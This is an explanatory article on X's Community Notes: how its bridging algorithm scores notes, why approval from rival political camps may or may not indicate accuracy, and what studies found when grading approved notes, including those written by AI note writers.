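# Accuracy and cross-partisan approval as targets for AI-written fact-check notes

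## What are Community Notes, and how does a note win approval from both sides?

Community Notes is a crowdsourced system for adding corrections and missing context to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes with links to sources and attach them to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors then rate the notes. X says a note becomes public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. To decide this, X uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. A note that passes is approved and appears beneath the post for everyone who sees it.

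The system started in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the designers, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that it had 500 participants on the first day and that people had to visit a separate website to read the notes. At that time, a note counted as valid if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so an organised group could get a note approved by supplying enough votes. The team replaced that rule with the bridging algorithm during the pilot, then began showing notes to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

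YouTube began testing its own version of Community Notes in 2024, and TikTok has one called Footnotes. Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and move to notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a document for the company's Oversight Board, a note is displayed only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful, which is essentially X's rule.

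On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI note writer, an automated account that submits notes through a public interface. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single AI writer, run by the Community Notes team, produced 52% of approved notes. Since February 2026 the language model Grok has also written first drafts that contributors improve through ratings and free-text suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). People still do the rating for all notes, including those written by AI.

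### From draft to display

Suppose a post presents a video as last night's bombing, and a contributor recognises the footage as two years old. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. They must then earn the ability to write notes, and they lose it if they keep writing notes that others find unhelpful. Their names do not appear on their notes; the early testers did not want theirs attached to a correction of, say, the President.

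The contributor writes two sentences about the footage, links to the original broadcast and submits the note. For now only other contributors can see it. Each of them can rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick tags that give reasons. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) gives "Incorrect information" and "Argumentative or biased language" as examples. Another tag, "Note Not Needed", means the rater thinks the post shouldn't carry any note.

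Ratings give each note one of three statuses. "Currently Rated Helpful" means the note is approved, and "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means its score has fallen below a lower limit. Notes in between are labeled "Needs More Ratings", which is where every note starts and most stay. Miller and colleagues report that, among human-written notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are approved and 9.0% are rated not helpful. About four in five of these notes therefore never get a verdict. The label "Needs More Ratings" is a little misleading for them, since more ratings may not help a note on which the two sides disagree.

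In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be rated helpful and about five to be rated not helpful. Under X's ranking guide, as revised in March 2025, a note that reaches helpful status stays hidden for at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, and for up to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that it will lose that status.

### The score

For the calculation, "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The core of the algorithm is a model that tries to reproduce all these ratings from a few hidden quantities. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own staff, set it out like this:

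$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

The left side of the equation is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$. The global mean $\mu$ measures how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept $i_u$ measures how much more lenient or severe this rater is. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ are positions on a single axis of viewpoint. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating if the rater and note are on the same side of zero, and is negative and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. Community Notes uses this as the note's helpfulness score when deciding whether to display the note.

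The model places raters closer together the more similarly they have rated the same notes, without using any labels for who is on the left or the right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) added a second axis to the model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters. The largest axis of disagreement was left–right politics.

X has added other components to this simple formula, including separate models for topics and groups of raters, but the formula apparently still explains most of the outcome. In an earlier one-axis fit, Andreou and Sirivianos found that the note intercept alone separated approved notes from those rated not helpful with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.880 for separating approved notes from all unapproved notes.

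The bridging comes from how the model is fitted. Many combinations of numbers reproduce the ratings about equally well, and the fitting procedure settles the matter by charging for large values (regularisation, in the jargon). It minimises

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + \lambda_f\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

with $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$, the penalties adding up over all raters and notes. An intercept therefore costs five times as much as a factor of the same size. Imagine ten raters from the same camp, each with a factor of 1, who all rate a note 0.8 above what the model would otherwise predict. A high note intercept would explain this, and so would a high note factor. The cheapest solution puts five parts in the factor for every part in the intercept, about 0.67 against 0.13. Praise from one camp thus ends up almost entirely as evidence of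 the note's political colour.

Once the other camp also praises the note, the factors can't explain the ratings, because a factor that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. Only the intercept can account for approval from both. Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

They set the approval threshold at an intercept of 0.40 and the "not helpful" threshold at −0.08. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026), which reruns the open-source core model, still uses both numbers. The live system also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which blocks notes with a strong lean regardless of their intercept.

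A note with few ratings starts at a disadvantage. If everything except the note intercept is held fixed, the score takes a simple form, which Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write out:

$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \left(r_{un} - \mu - i_u - f_u f_n\right)}{N + \lambda_i}$$

The numerator adds up what is left of each rating after subtracting leniency and viewpoint. The denominator is the number of ratings $N$ plus the penalty, so the result is an average pulled toward zero, more strongly when $N$ is small. With the penalty at 0.15, the discount is 13% after one rating and 1.5% after ten. That discount is too small to explain by itself why notes need about ten ratings. Two other things probably matter more. The first few raters may all come from one camp, in which case most of their approval goes into the viewpoint factor. Wojcik and colleagues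 also excluded notes with fewer than five ratings from the fit.

The algorithm also filters out some raters. The 2022 version ran twice. After the first run, it gave every note a provisional label and dropped raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for note writers, this removed roughly half of all raters and ratings before the final run.

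### Two notes with the same average

This example shows the effect, using invented numbers but the real penalties. Raters fall into two camps, green with a factor of 1 and orange with a factor of −1. The global mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for everyone, and each note gets ten ratings.

| | Green ratings | Orange ratings | Plain average | Note factor | Helpfulness score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
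| Note A | 8 helpful | 2 not helpful | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Needs More Ratings |
| Note B | 3 helpful, 2 somewhat helpful | 3 helpful, 2 somewhat helpful | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.59 | Currently Rated Helpful |

The model gives these notes different scores, although a simple vote count would not distinguish them. In this set-up, a note's score is close to the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus the baseline of 0.2. For note A, the camps average 1 and 0, so the midpoint is 0.5 and the score is about 0.3. For note B, both camps average 0.8, so the score is about 0.6.

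Note A had a high plain average because eight of its ten raters were green. With five raters from each camp, voting along the same lines, its plain average would drop to 0.5, but its score would stay at about 0.3. The score corrects for the mix of raters but does not penalize division itself. A note that five green and five orange raters all call "somewhat helpful" also scores about 0.3, so only the note factor, not the intercept, distinguishes lukewarm agreement from a split between the camps.

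"Approval from both sides" is also a matter of degree, since the core model does not require a majority on each side. Suppose all five green raters choose "helpful", while one orange rater chooses "helpful", one "somewhat helpful" and three "not helpful". The note has a score of 0.44 and a factor of 0.35, so it passes both tests even though most orange raters rejected it. This result depends heavily on the invented baseline, and the live system applies further checks, including a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and filters based on the tags.

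### Helpful and true

The formula uses only a grid of ratings, not the text of the note, its sources or the post. Two notes with the same ratings from the same people get the same score, even if one of them is false.

Raters say whether they found a note helpful, not whether it is true. A note's acceptability is how willing raters on both sides are to call it helpful, for whatever reasons. Its accuracy is whether its claims are true, supported by its sources and not misleading by omission, judged independently of the ratings. A rater who spots an error can vote "not helpful" and tick "Incorrect information", and many surely do. But accuracy affects the score only through raters who notice an error and vote accordingly.

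Wojcik and colleagues recognized from the beginning that a note's ratings might not match its accuracy. People may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative or reads badly, and large groups may rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. The researchers therefore wanted notes to be "objectively informative" as well as popular, and ran survey experiments to test this. They measured whether people who saw a note agreed less with the post's main claim than people who did not, and found that agreement fell by about 26% in the final survey. This measure does not show whether the notes were accurate, since a persuasive false note on a true post would also reduce agreement.

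Later work has the same problem with its terms. Goyal and colleagues call the note intercept "note quality", a natural name for what remains after subtracting the effect of viewpoint. But they also write that there is no ground truth for note quality, and they judge their improved algorithm by measures such as how quickly its estimates settle and how well they resist manipulation.

The designers do not promise a verdict on truth. In the interview, Emily Thai, who worked on the project as a consultant, says the team avoids the phrase "fact check" throughout the product. Keith Coleman, the vice-president in charge, doubts there is much point in showing a correct note that will not inform anybody, since people who find it unfair may come to trust the whole system less. The team therefore leaves some correct notes hidden by design.

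## Why might approval from both sides track truth, and when should it fail to?

A misleading note can easily win over one political camp. If it makes a politician the camp dislikes look foolish, few members will open the sources before voting "helpful". Members of the other camp have a motive to look for the mistake, so their approval should count for more than another hundred votes from the first camp. This argument for treating approval from both sides as evidence of accuracy depends on the two sides making different mistakes.

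Suppose the green and orange camps each approve 60% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. Approval from green alone is then three times as likely for an accurate note as for an inaccurate one. If the camps' mistakes are unrelated, both approve 36% of accurate notes (0.6 × 0.6) but only 4% of inaccurate ones (0.2 × 0.2), and the ratio rises to nine. In general, the ratios for the two camps multiply:

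$$\frac{P(\text{both approve}\mid\text{accurate})}{P(\text{both approve}\mid\text{inaccurate})} = \frac{P(\text{green}\mid\text{accurate})}{P(\text{green}\mid\text{inaccurate})}\times\frac{P(\text{orange}\mid\text{accurate})}{P(\text{orange}\mid\text{inaccurate})}$$

### The independence condition

The multiplication is valid only if the camps' judgments are independent given the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, call this state-conditional independence, where the "state" is the fact that makes an opinion correct. Once someone knows that a note is inaccurate, learning that the green camp approved it should not help them predict whether the orange camp will. If both camps are any good at recognising accurate notes, they will still agree often, because they are responding to the same facts.

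Independence is not even the best case. The table below keeps the invented rates and changes only which inaccurate notes the camps fall for.

| Mistakes on inaccurate notes | Inaccurate notes both camps approve | Accurate notes both camps approve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same notes | 0% | 36% | unlimited |
| Independent | 4% | 36% | 9 |
| Always on the same notes | 20% | 36% | 1.8 |

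If each camp is fooled only by inaccurate notes that favor its own side, no inaccurate note is approved by both. If both camps are always fooled by the same notes, approval from both is weaker evidence of accuracy than approval from green alone, which had a ratio of three. This is because also requiring the orange camp's approval removes many accurate notes and none of the inaccurate ones.

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the classic result about independent judgments. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being correct, and the voters' successes are independent, then the majority's chance of being correct rises toward 100% as the group grows. With voters who are correct 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is correct about 75% of the time and a majority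 of 101 about 98%. The voters need not be equally competent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) states that an average competence above one half is enough under mild conditions, provided independence holds. It also describes independence as perhaps the hardest assumption to relax.

A secret ballot does not guarantee that raters' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. These common causes limit how accurate a crowd can become. For example, 90% of notes might be easy, with each rater judging them correctly 80% of the time, while the other 10% rest on misleading evidence and each rater gets them right only 30% of the time. The average rater is then right 75%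 of the time, well above one half. As the crowd grows, the accuracy of its majority verdict approaches 90% but goes no higher, because adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading notes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem for realistic conditions of this sort, under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

Political camps are one common cause. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people turned to the politically like-minded for help on tasks unrelated to politics, even when others were more accurate. Fifty votes from one camp may therefore contain little more information than a handful. The bridging algorithm allows for this by, in effect, treating the camps more like two jurors who must agree than like a large jury voting by majority. The jury theorem doesn't directly cover such a rule.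 Unlike a majority vote, requiring agreement reduces the share of accurate notes that pass, from 60% to 36% in the example.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have mostly tested crowds on news articles, judging their ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. In the best-known experiment, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, 2021) took 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They asked 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate 20 articles each from the headline and opening lines alone. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

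When laypeople saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, which was not significantly different. With 22 laypeople, the correlation between the crowd's average and the fact-checkers' average was 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three experts' ratings is less noisy than a single expert's. Still, when Allen and colleagues paired a random true article with a random article that was not true, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time.

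The crowd did best where the answer was clear. The corresponding figure was 90–92% on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed and 74–78% on articles where they disagreed. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats alone was not significantly better than a politically balanced one.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, came closer to testing agreement between camps. They collected ratings of 368 articles, each from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives, under three conditions. One group only read the article. Another also had to search for evidence and submit a link. A third group did not search but reviewed links the searchers had found, selected to include those popular with liberals and with conservatives. The researchers then measured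 how well each crowd predicted the rating of a journalist left out of the comparison panel.

| | Read only | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | about 15 | more than 54 |

Searching helped on every measure. Raters who read the same links agreed most across party lines, but raters who searched for themselves came closer to the journalists once the researchers averaged several ratings. Resnick and colleagues suspect that reading the same links gave people the same errors. The experiment therefore offers a small case in which more agreement did not mean more accuracy. Community Notes raters are somewhat like the raters who read the same links, since everyone who rates a note sees the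 same sources beneath it.

The evidence is mixed. Godel and colleagues, whose articles Resnick and colleagues reused, found that crowds did worse than a journalist at judging popular news soon after publication. But *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reports strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across many designs and groups of participants. Most likely, crowds can judge accuracy well when asked to, especially if they do some research first.

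The standard itself is open to dispute. In Resnick and colleagues' study, liberal raters agreed with the journalists more than conservative raters did. The researchers note that this could reflect better judgment among liberals or a bias that liberals and journalists share, and that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Groups drawn from a single party can also become more accurate. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) put people into groups of only Democrats or only Republicans and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing what others in their group had said. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual answers became 35% more accurate, and the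 two parties' answers moved closer together although neither party saw the other's. So agreement within one party can be informative. Becker cautioned that the participants had a motive to be accurate and that a group that wants to stir up controversy may behave differently, which matters for social media.

Diversity seems to help with longer pieces of work too. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams produced better articles than uniform or moderate teams. However, Wikipedia editors could rewrite each other's text, whereas someone rating a note can only vote on it.

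Unlike participants in the article experiments, Community Notes contributors choose what they work on. Allen and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to the Birdwatch pilot for this reason. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Martel, Allen and Rand found that partisans mostly target the other side. The researchers also gave professional fact-checkers 57 tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases, MIT Sloan reports. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient test, and it covers the posts rather than the notes beneath them. Still, the result suggests that partisans looking for their opponents' mistakes often find real ones.

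Wojcik and colleagues made one direct comparison between bridging and ordinary voting, in a December 2021 survey. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old supermajority rule. The researchers used this survey to pick the winning algorithm, so it probably overstates that algorithm's advantage. Like the later survey with the 26% effect, it measured persuasion rather than accuracy.

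### When both sides approve the wrong note

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to explain what bridging can and can't correct. A person's judgment is the truth, plus an offset common to that person's group, plus individual noise:

$$\text{judgment} = \text{truth} + \text{group offset} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging many people removes the noise. To see what happens to the offsets, split them into a part $c$ that both camps share and a part $d$ that pushes them in opposite directions. Green's average is then truth $+\,c + d$ and orange's is truth $+\,c - d$. The midpoint between them is

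$$\frac{(\text{truth} + c + d) + (\text{truth} + c - d)}{2} = \text{truth} + c$$

The partisan part is gone, but the shared part, $c$, remains in full. Since a note's helpfulness score is roughly the midpoint between the two camps' averages, less a baseline, it also contains $c$. More ratings cannot separate $c$ from the truth, because both raise the two camps' ratings equally. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* lists the absence of such a common bias as a condition for the wisdom of crowds, separate from uncorrelated errors.

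One source of shared error is a false belief common to both sides. Liberals and conservatives may both find a note helpful when it repeats a nutrition myth they already believe. Requiring approval from both sides does little to catch such errors, because politics doesn't divide the raters on these topics. In Resnick and colleagues' study, the average liberal and conservative ratings of non-political articles from Facebook correlated at 0.90 even among people who did no research, compared with 0.69 for political articles. Much of that agreement was surely about the truth, but approval from a second group adds little protection when its judgments are so similar to the first group's.

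Style can also win approval from both sides. A calm, fluent note with an impressive link may please everyone, whether or not the link supports its claim. Strictly, this is not a mistake, since raters judge helpfulness. The algorithm will find common ground of any kind. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used the same scoring model with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to find statements with a high intercept and little slant. The process produced joint demands to world leaders, and every demand had at least 84% support on each side. The formula worked just as well there, although a demand cannot be true or false in the way that a note can.

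Both camps may also trust the same wrong source. If the police misidentify a suspect and every news agency repeats the name, a careful green rater and a careful orange rater will reach the same false conclusion. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that the jury theorem can fail even when the leader's opinions are reliable, because voters' beliefs become correlated. A crowd can still benefit from a good source, but their agreement is then weaker evidence than their number suggests.

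*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) finds that communication spreads good information but can also make people's beliefs too alike for the crowd to correct its errors. In the model, moderate communication brought large gains, even when people mostly talked to others like themselves. On X, raters have usually seen the post, the replies and the surrounding argument before they vote, so their judgments are probably far from independent.

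### When one side rejects the truth

All the failures so far let inaccurate notes through, but an accurate note can also be blocked when one camp dislikes its conclusion. The cause is then that camp's poor judgment rather than a mistake both camps share. If orange raters reject the note because of its conclusion, it fails however many green raters check the source. The same partisan suspicion that helps raters catch falsehoods flattering to the other camp also leads them to reject unwelcome facts.

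*Do you really believe that?* reports that, when asked for their attitudes, about 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected the statement that an area's racial make-up has any link to its crime rate. When the researchers instead asked for numerical estimates and paid people for accuracy, no comparable groups gave extreme answers. Some of the people who rejected the statements therefore seem to have been taking a side while knowing roughly what the data showed.

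X doesn't pay its raters for accuracy, and its 2022 filter on raters rewarded agreement with the crowd instead. If contributors vote the way those respondents answered the attitude questions, some accurate notes will fail even though many of the people voting against them could have given the correct figure.

### Two kinds of error

A system that requires approval from both sides can approve an inaccurate note or leave an accurate one hidden. Mistakes that both camps share mainly lead it to approve inaccurate notes, while mistakes confined to one camp mainly keep accurate notes hidden. The two errors can occur at very different rates.

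Suppose 1,000 notes are submitted and 80% of them are accurate. Of the accurate notes, 12% win approval, compared with 2% of the inaccurate ones. These rates are invented, but they give an overall approval rate of 10%, which is close to the real rate for human-written notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 96 | 704 | 800 |
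| Inaccurate | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem gives the precision, the share of approved notes that are accurate:

$$P(\text{accurate}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{0.80\times0.12}{0.80\times0.12 + 0.20\times0.02} = \frac{0.096}{0.100} = 96\%$$

Readers can trust the notes they see, but 88% of accurate notes stay hidden from everyone outside the programme. Lack of approval is also almost no evidence that a note is wrong, since 704 of the 900 unapproved notes (78%) are accurate, compared with 80% of all notes.

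Approval from both camps can track accuracy even if neither camp judges notes very well. Suppose each camp approves about 35% of accurate notes and 14% of inaccurate ones, and their votes are independent given a note's accuracy. Both camps will then approve about 12% of accurate notes (0.35 × 0.35) and 2% of inaccurate ones (0.14 × 0.14).

Coverage, the share of misleading posts that receive an approved note, differs from the 12%. Several people may write accurate notes on the same post, and only one needs approval, while many misleading posts never attract a note. But if 88% of accurate notes stay hidden, coverage will be poor unless most misleading posts attract several notes.

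High precision is less impressive than it sounds because it depends heavily on what people submit. If only half of submitted notes were accurate and the approval rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 86%. Even if approval were unrelated to accuracy, precision in the original example would still be 80%. Judging approval therefore requires comparing the accuracy of approved notes with that of notes that failed.

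Shared mistakes and one camp's hostility can both lower precision. If shared mistakes triple the approval rate of inaccurate notes to 6%, precision drops from 96% to 89%. If instead one camp's hostility halves the approval rate of accurate notes to 6%, precision drops only to 92%, but 94% of accurate notes stay hidden. An AI writer that learned to win more approvals might be raising either rate, and its approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

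Hiding a note can also mislead readers. Allen and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which people take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has verified the claim. On topics where one camp reliably votes down accurate notes, readers would see uncorrected posts and might assume they had been verified.

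## Are the notes that win approval correct?

The most direct way to measure precision is to have someone check the claims in a random sample of approved notes, and in failed notes for comparison, without seeing the ratings. Researchers have done parts of this, mainly for notes about health. One team found 97.5% of the notes in its sample entirely accurate, while only about 75% of the approved notes in another team's sample passed its accuracy tests. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the two teams counted as accurate.

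### The first evaluations

The 2022 Birdwatch evaluation measured persuasion and did not grade notes for accuracy. For the final survey, Wojcik and colleagues took 103 recent notes with fairly high scores, though not necessarily high enough for display, and removed unsuitable ones, such as notes on deleted tweets, leaving 46. Of the Twitter users who judged whether a note was helpful, 64% said it was. The researchers also read notes to see whether the algorithm's choices looked sensible, but they published no grades and warned that notes are "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

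The survey also suggests that asking the public to grade accuracy would not work well. People who saw a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, but they were not significantly less likely to call the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people call a tweet accurate because it speaks to a larger truth, even when they accept that its specific claim is wrong.

Professional fact-checks offer another indirect comparison. According to *Readable and neutral?*, Pilarski and colleagues compared Community Notes with "snoping", in which users reply to posts with corrections based mainly on professional fact-checks. When both covered the same post, they largely agreed on whether it was true. This agreement supports the contributors' verdicts on posts, but a note can reach the right verdict and still contain a false statement or a useless link.

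A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by researchers at the University of California San Diego, directly graded the accuracy of notes on COVID-19 vaccines. The university's press release, *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, describes the method. The team collected notes from 12 December 2022 to 12 December 2023. Of 45,783 notes, 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination, and the team graded a random sample of 205, according to *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

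The graders, who worked with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist, rated 200 of the 205 notes in the sample entirely accurate (97.5%), four partially accurate (2%) and one inaccurate (0.5%). "Partially accurate" meant that a note dealt with conclusions that scientists still debate, so those four notes were not necessarily wrong.

The grading seems reliable, since the graders agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes before they settled their differences. Sampling error is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99% for the share of entirely accurate notes. The sample very likely consists of approved notes. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, count about 365,000 notes written in 2023, so the 45,783 must be a selection. They make up about one note in eight, which is close to the usual approval rate.

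The study's topic is a more serious limitation. About half of the notes (51%) concerned supposed side effects of the vaccines, and another 37% concerned conspiracy theories. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". It is fairly easy to write an accurate note about the claim that vaccines contain microchips. By 2023 contributors could also draw on large clinical trials and years of safety monitoring, while someone writing about a bombing the night before has no comparable evidence.

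The study also did not grade notes that failed to win approval. If nearly all vaccine notes were accurate, approved or not, then the 97.5% figure reflects the people who wrote the notes more than the algorithm that selected them.

### Do the sources support the notes?

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, did include notes that failed. They gathered English-language health notes up to August 2025 and found 3,713 with a verdict, of which contributors had approved 2,971 and rated 742 not helpful. Of the rejected notes, 634 had valid links to sources. The researchers added a random sample of 634 approved notes, which gave them 1,268 in all, and put every note through three automated tests in order:

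- **Relevance.** The language model GPT-4.1 read the post and a passage from each cited source, then decided whether at least one passage helped a reader to assess the post's claim.
- **Correctness.** GPT-4.1 compared the note with the same passages and failed it if it distorted any of them.
- **Helpfulness.** HealthJudge, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on contributors' past verdicts, predicted whether contributors would call the note helpful.

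A note that failed one test did not go on to the next. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Wu and colleagues report.

| | Approved notes | Notes rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 634 | 634 |
| Passed relevance | 566 (89.3%) | 453 (71.5%) |
| Also passed correctness | 477 (75.2%) | 281 (44.3%) |
| Also passed helpfulness | 464 (73.2%) | 35 (5.5%) |

The headline result is that only 73.19% of approved notes passed all three tests. The share that passed both the relevance and correctness tests, 75.2%, is a better measure of accuracy, because the helpfulness test predicts approval and has little to do with truth. On relevance, 68 notes (10.7%) failed, although the paper's text gives 11.7%. Another 89 notes (14.0%) failed on correctness.

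In this study, a note is "correct" if it is faithful to the source it cites, even if that source is a bad study. A true note with the wrong link is therefore not correct. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. Contributors approved a note that linked to the association's general advice on heart disease, which did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. A note denying that the association gave this warning would be true, but readers could not confirm it from that link.

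Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that had relevant sources but failed on correctness, first separately and then together. They found three recurring errors. Some notes made claims that the source did not support. Others got details from the source wrong or presented them selectively. Others overgeneralised, as a note would if it applied a finding about hospital patients to everyone. All three are defects if accuracy requires sources to support a note's claims, but the correction itself can still be true. For example, a note can overstate the strength of the evidence against a miracle cure and still be right that the cure does not work.

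Wu and colleagues found that raters approved some notes whose links failed to support them. They conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, but they did not measure the notes' fluency, so this explanation is a guess. Raters may not have opened the links, or they may have known from elsewhere that the note was right.

The automated judge, GPT-4.1, may also be unreliable because it saw only part of each source. Software split each web page into passages of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and gave the model only the passage that most resembled the post. A note could therefore fail because the sentence supporting it was elsewhere on the page. Approved notes also had more links, about 2.1 each compared with 1.4 for rejected notes. Since distorting a single passage was enough to fail a note on correctness, the extra links gave approved notes more chances to fail,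 though also more chances to pass on relevance.

Three graduate students checked 100 of the model's correctness judgments and accepted 99 by majority vote. This is weaker evidence than grading the notes from scratch would have been, because the students saw the model's verdict and reasoning, along with the same short passages, and judged only whether the reasoning was sound. Wu and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check.

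The same judge graded approved and rejected notes, so these problems affect the comparison between them less than they affect the 75.2% figure. The judge rated 75% of approved notes relevant and correct, compared with 44% of rejected notes, so approval was some evidence of accuracy.

However, contributors also approved many notes that failed the source tests. If the pass rates in the two samples hold for all 3,713 health notes with a verdict, contributors would have approved 87% of the about 2,560 notes that passed both tests and 64% of the about 1,150 that failed at least one. Both percentages would be far lower if they included notes without a verdict, which made up 87.9% of the health notes. Wu and colleagues did not grade any of those, so their study cannot show how often accurate and inaccurate notes win approval in general.

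### Approved notes on posts that Grok judged accurate

Wack and Warren's study, from October 2026, covers all topics but grades the posts instead of the notes. People on X often reply to a post by tagging Grok and asking whether the post is true. Wack and Warren sampled these requests from January and February 2026 and traced them to 29,294 posts, excluding replies and deleted posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them accurate. The researchers then looked up which posts had an approved note.

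Approved notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate (roughly 650 and 152 posts, respectively). Grok rarely had an approved note to copy from, since only 5.7% of the posts with such a note showed one before the first request.

The fourfold difference comes from both writers and raters, but more from the writers' choice of posts. Contributors wrote notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts that Grok rated inaccurate and 10.0% of those it rated accurate, a ratio of 2.5. Raters also favoured notes on the inaccurate posts. Among posts with a note calling them misleading, 27.5% of the inaccurate ones and 15.5% of the accurate ones ended up with an approved note, a ratio of 1.8. The product of the two ratios is about 4.5, close to the overall difference.

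A note on an accurate post can also be correct. For example, a post might correctly report that a city's murders doubled, and a note might add that they rose from one to two. Wack and Warren used another language model, Claude, to classify the objections in all 171 approved notes on the 152 posts.

| What the note objected to | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 98 | 57.3% |
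| The framing or implication misleads, though the facts stand | 35 | 20.5% |
| Context is missing | 11 | 6.4% |
| The claim was accurate but is now out of date | 10 | 5.8% |
| A minor detail is wrong | 8 | 4.7% |
| Other or no category | 9 | 5.3% |

The four categories in which notes do not dispute the post's central claim contain 64 notes, or 37.4%. One of these notes says "the core story is true" before correcting two smaller facts. Grok's verdict on the post is no reason to think any of the 64 is inaccurate. No human checked Claude's classification, so the exact shares are uncertain.

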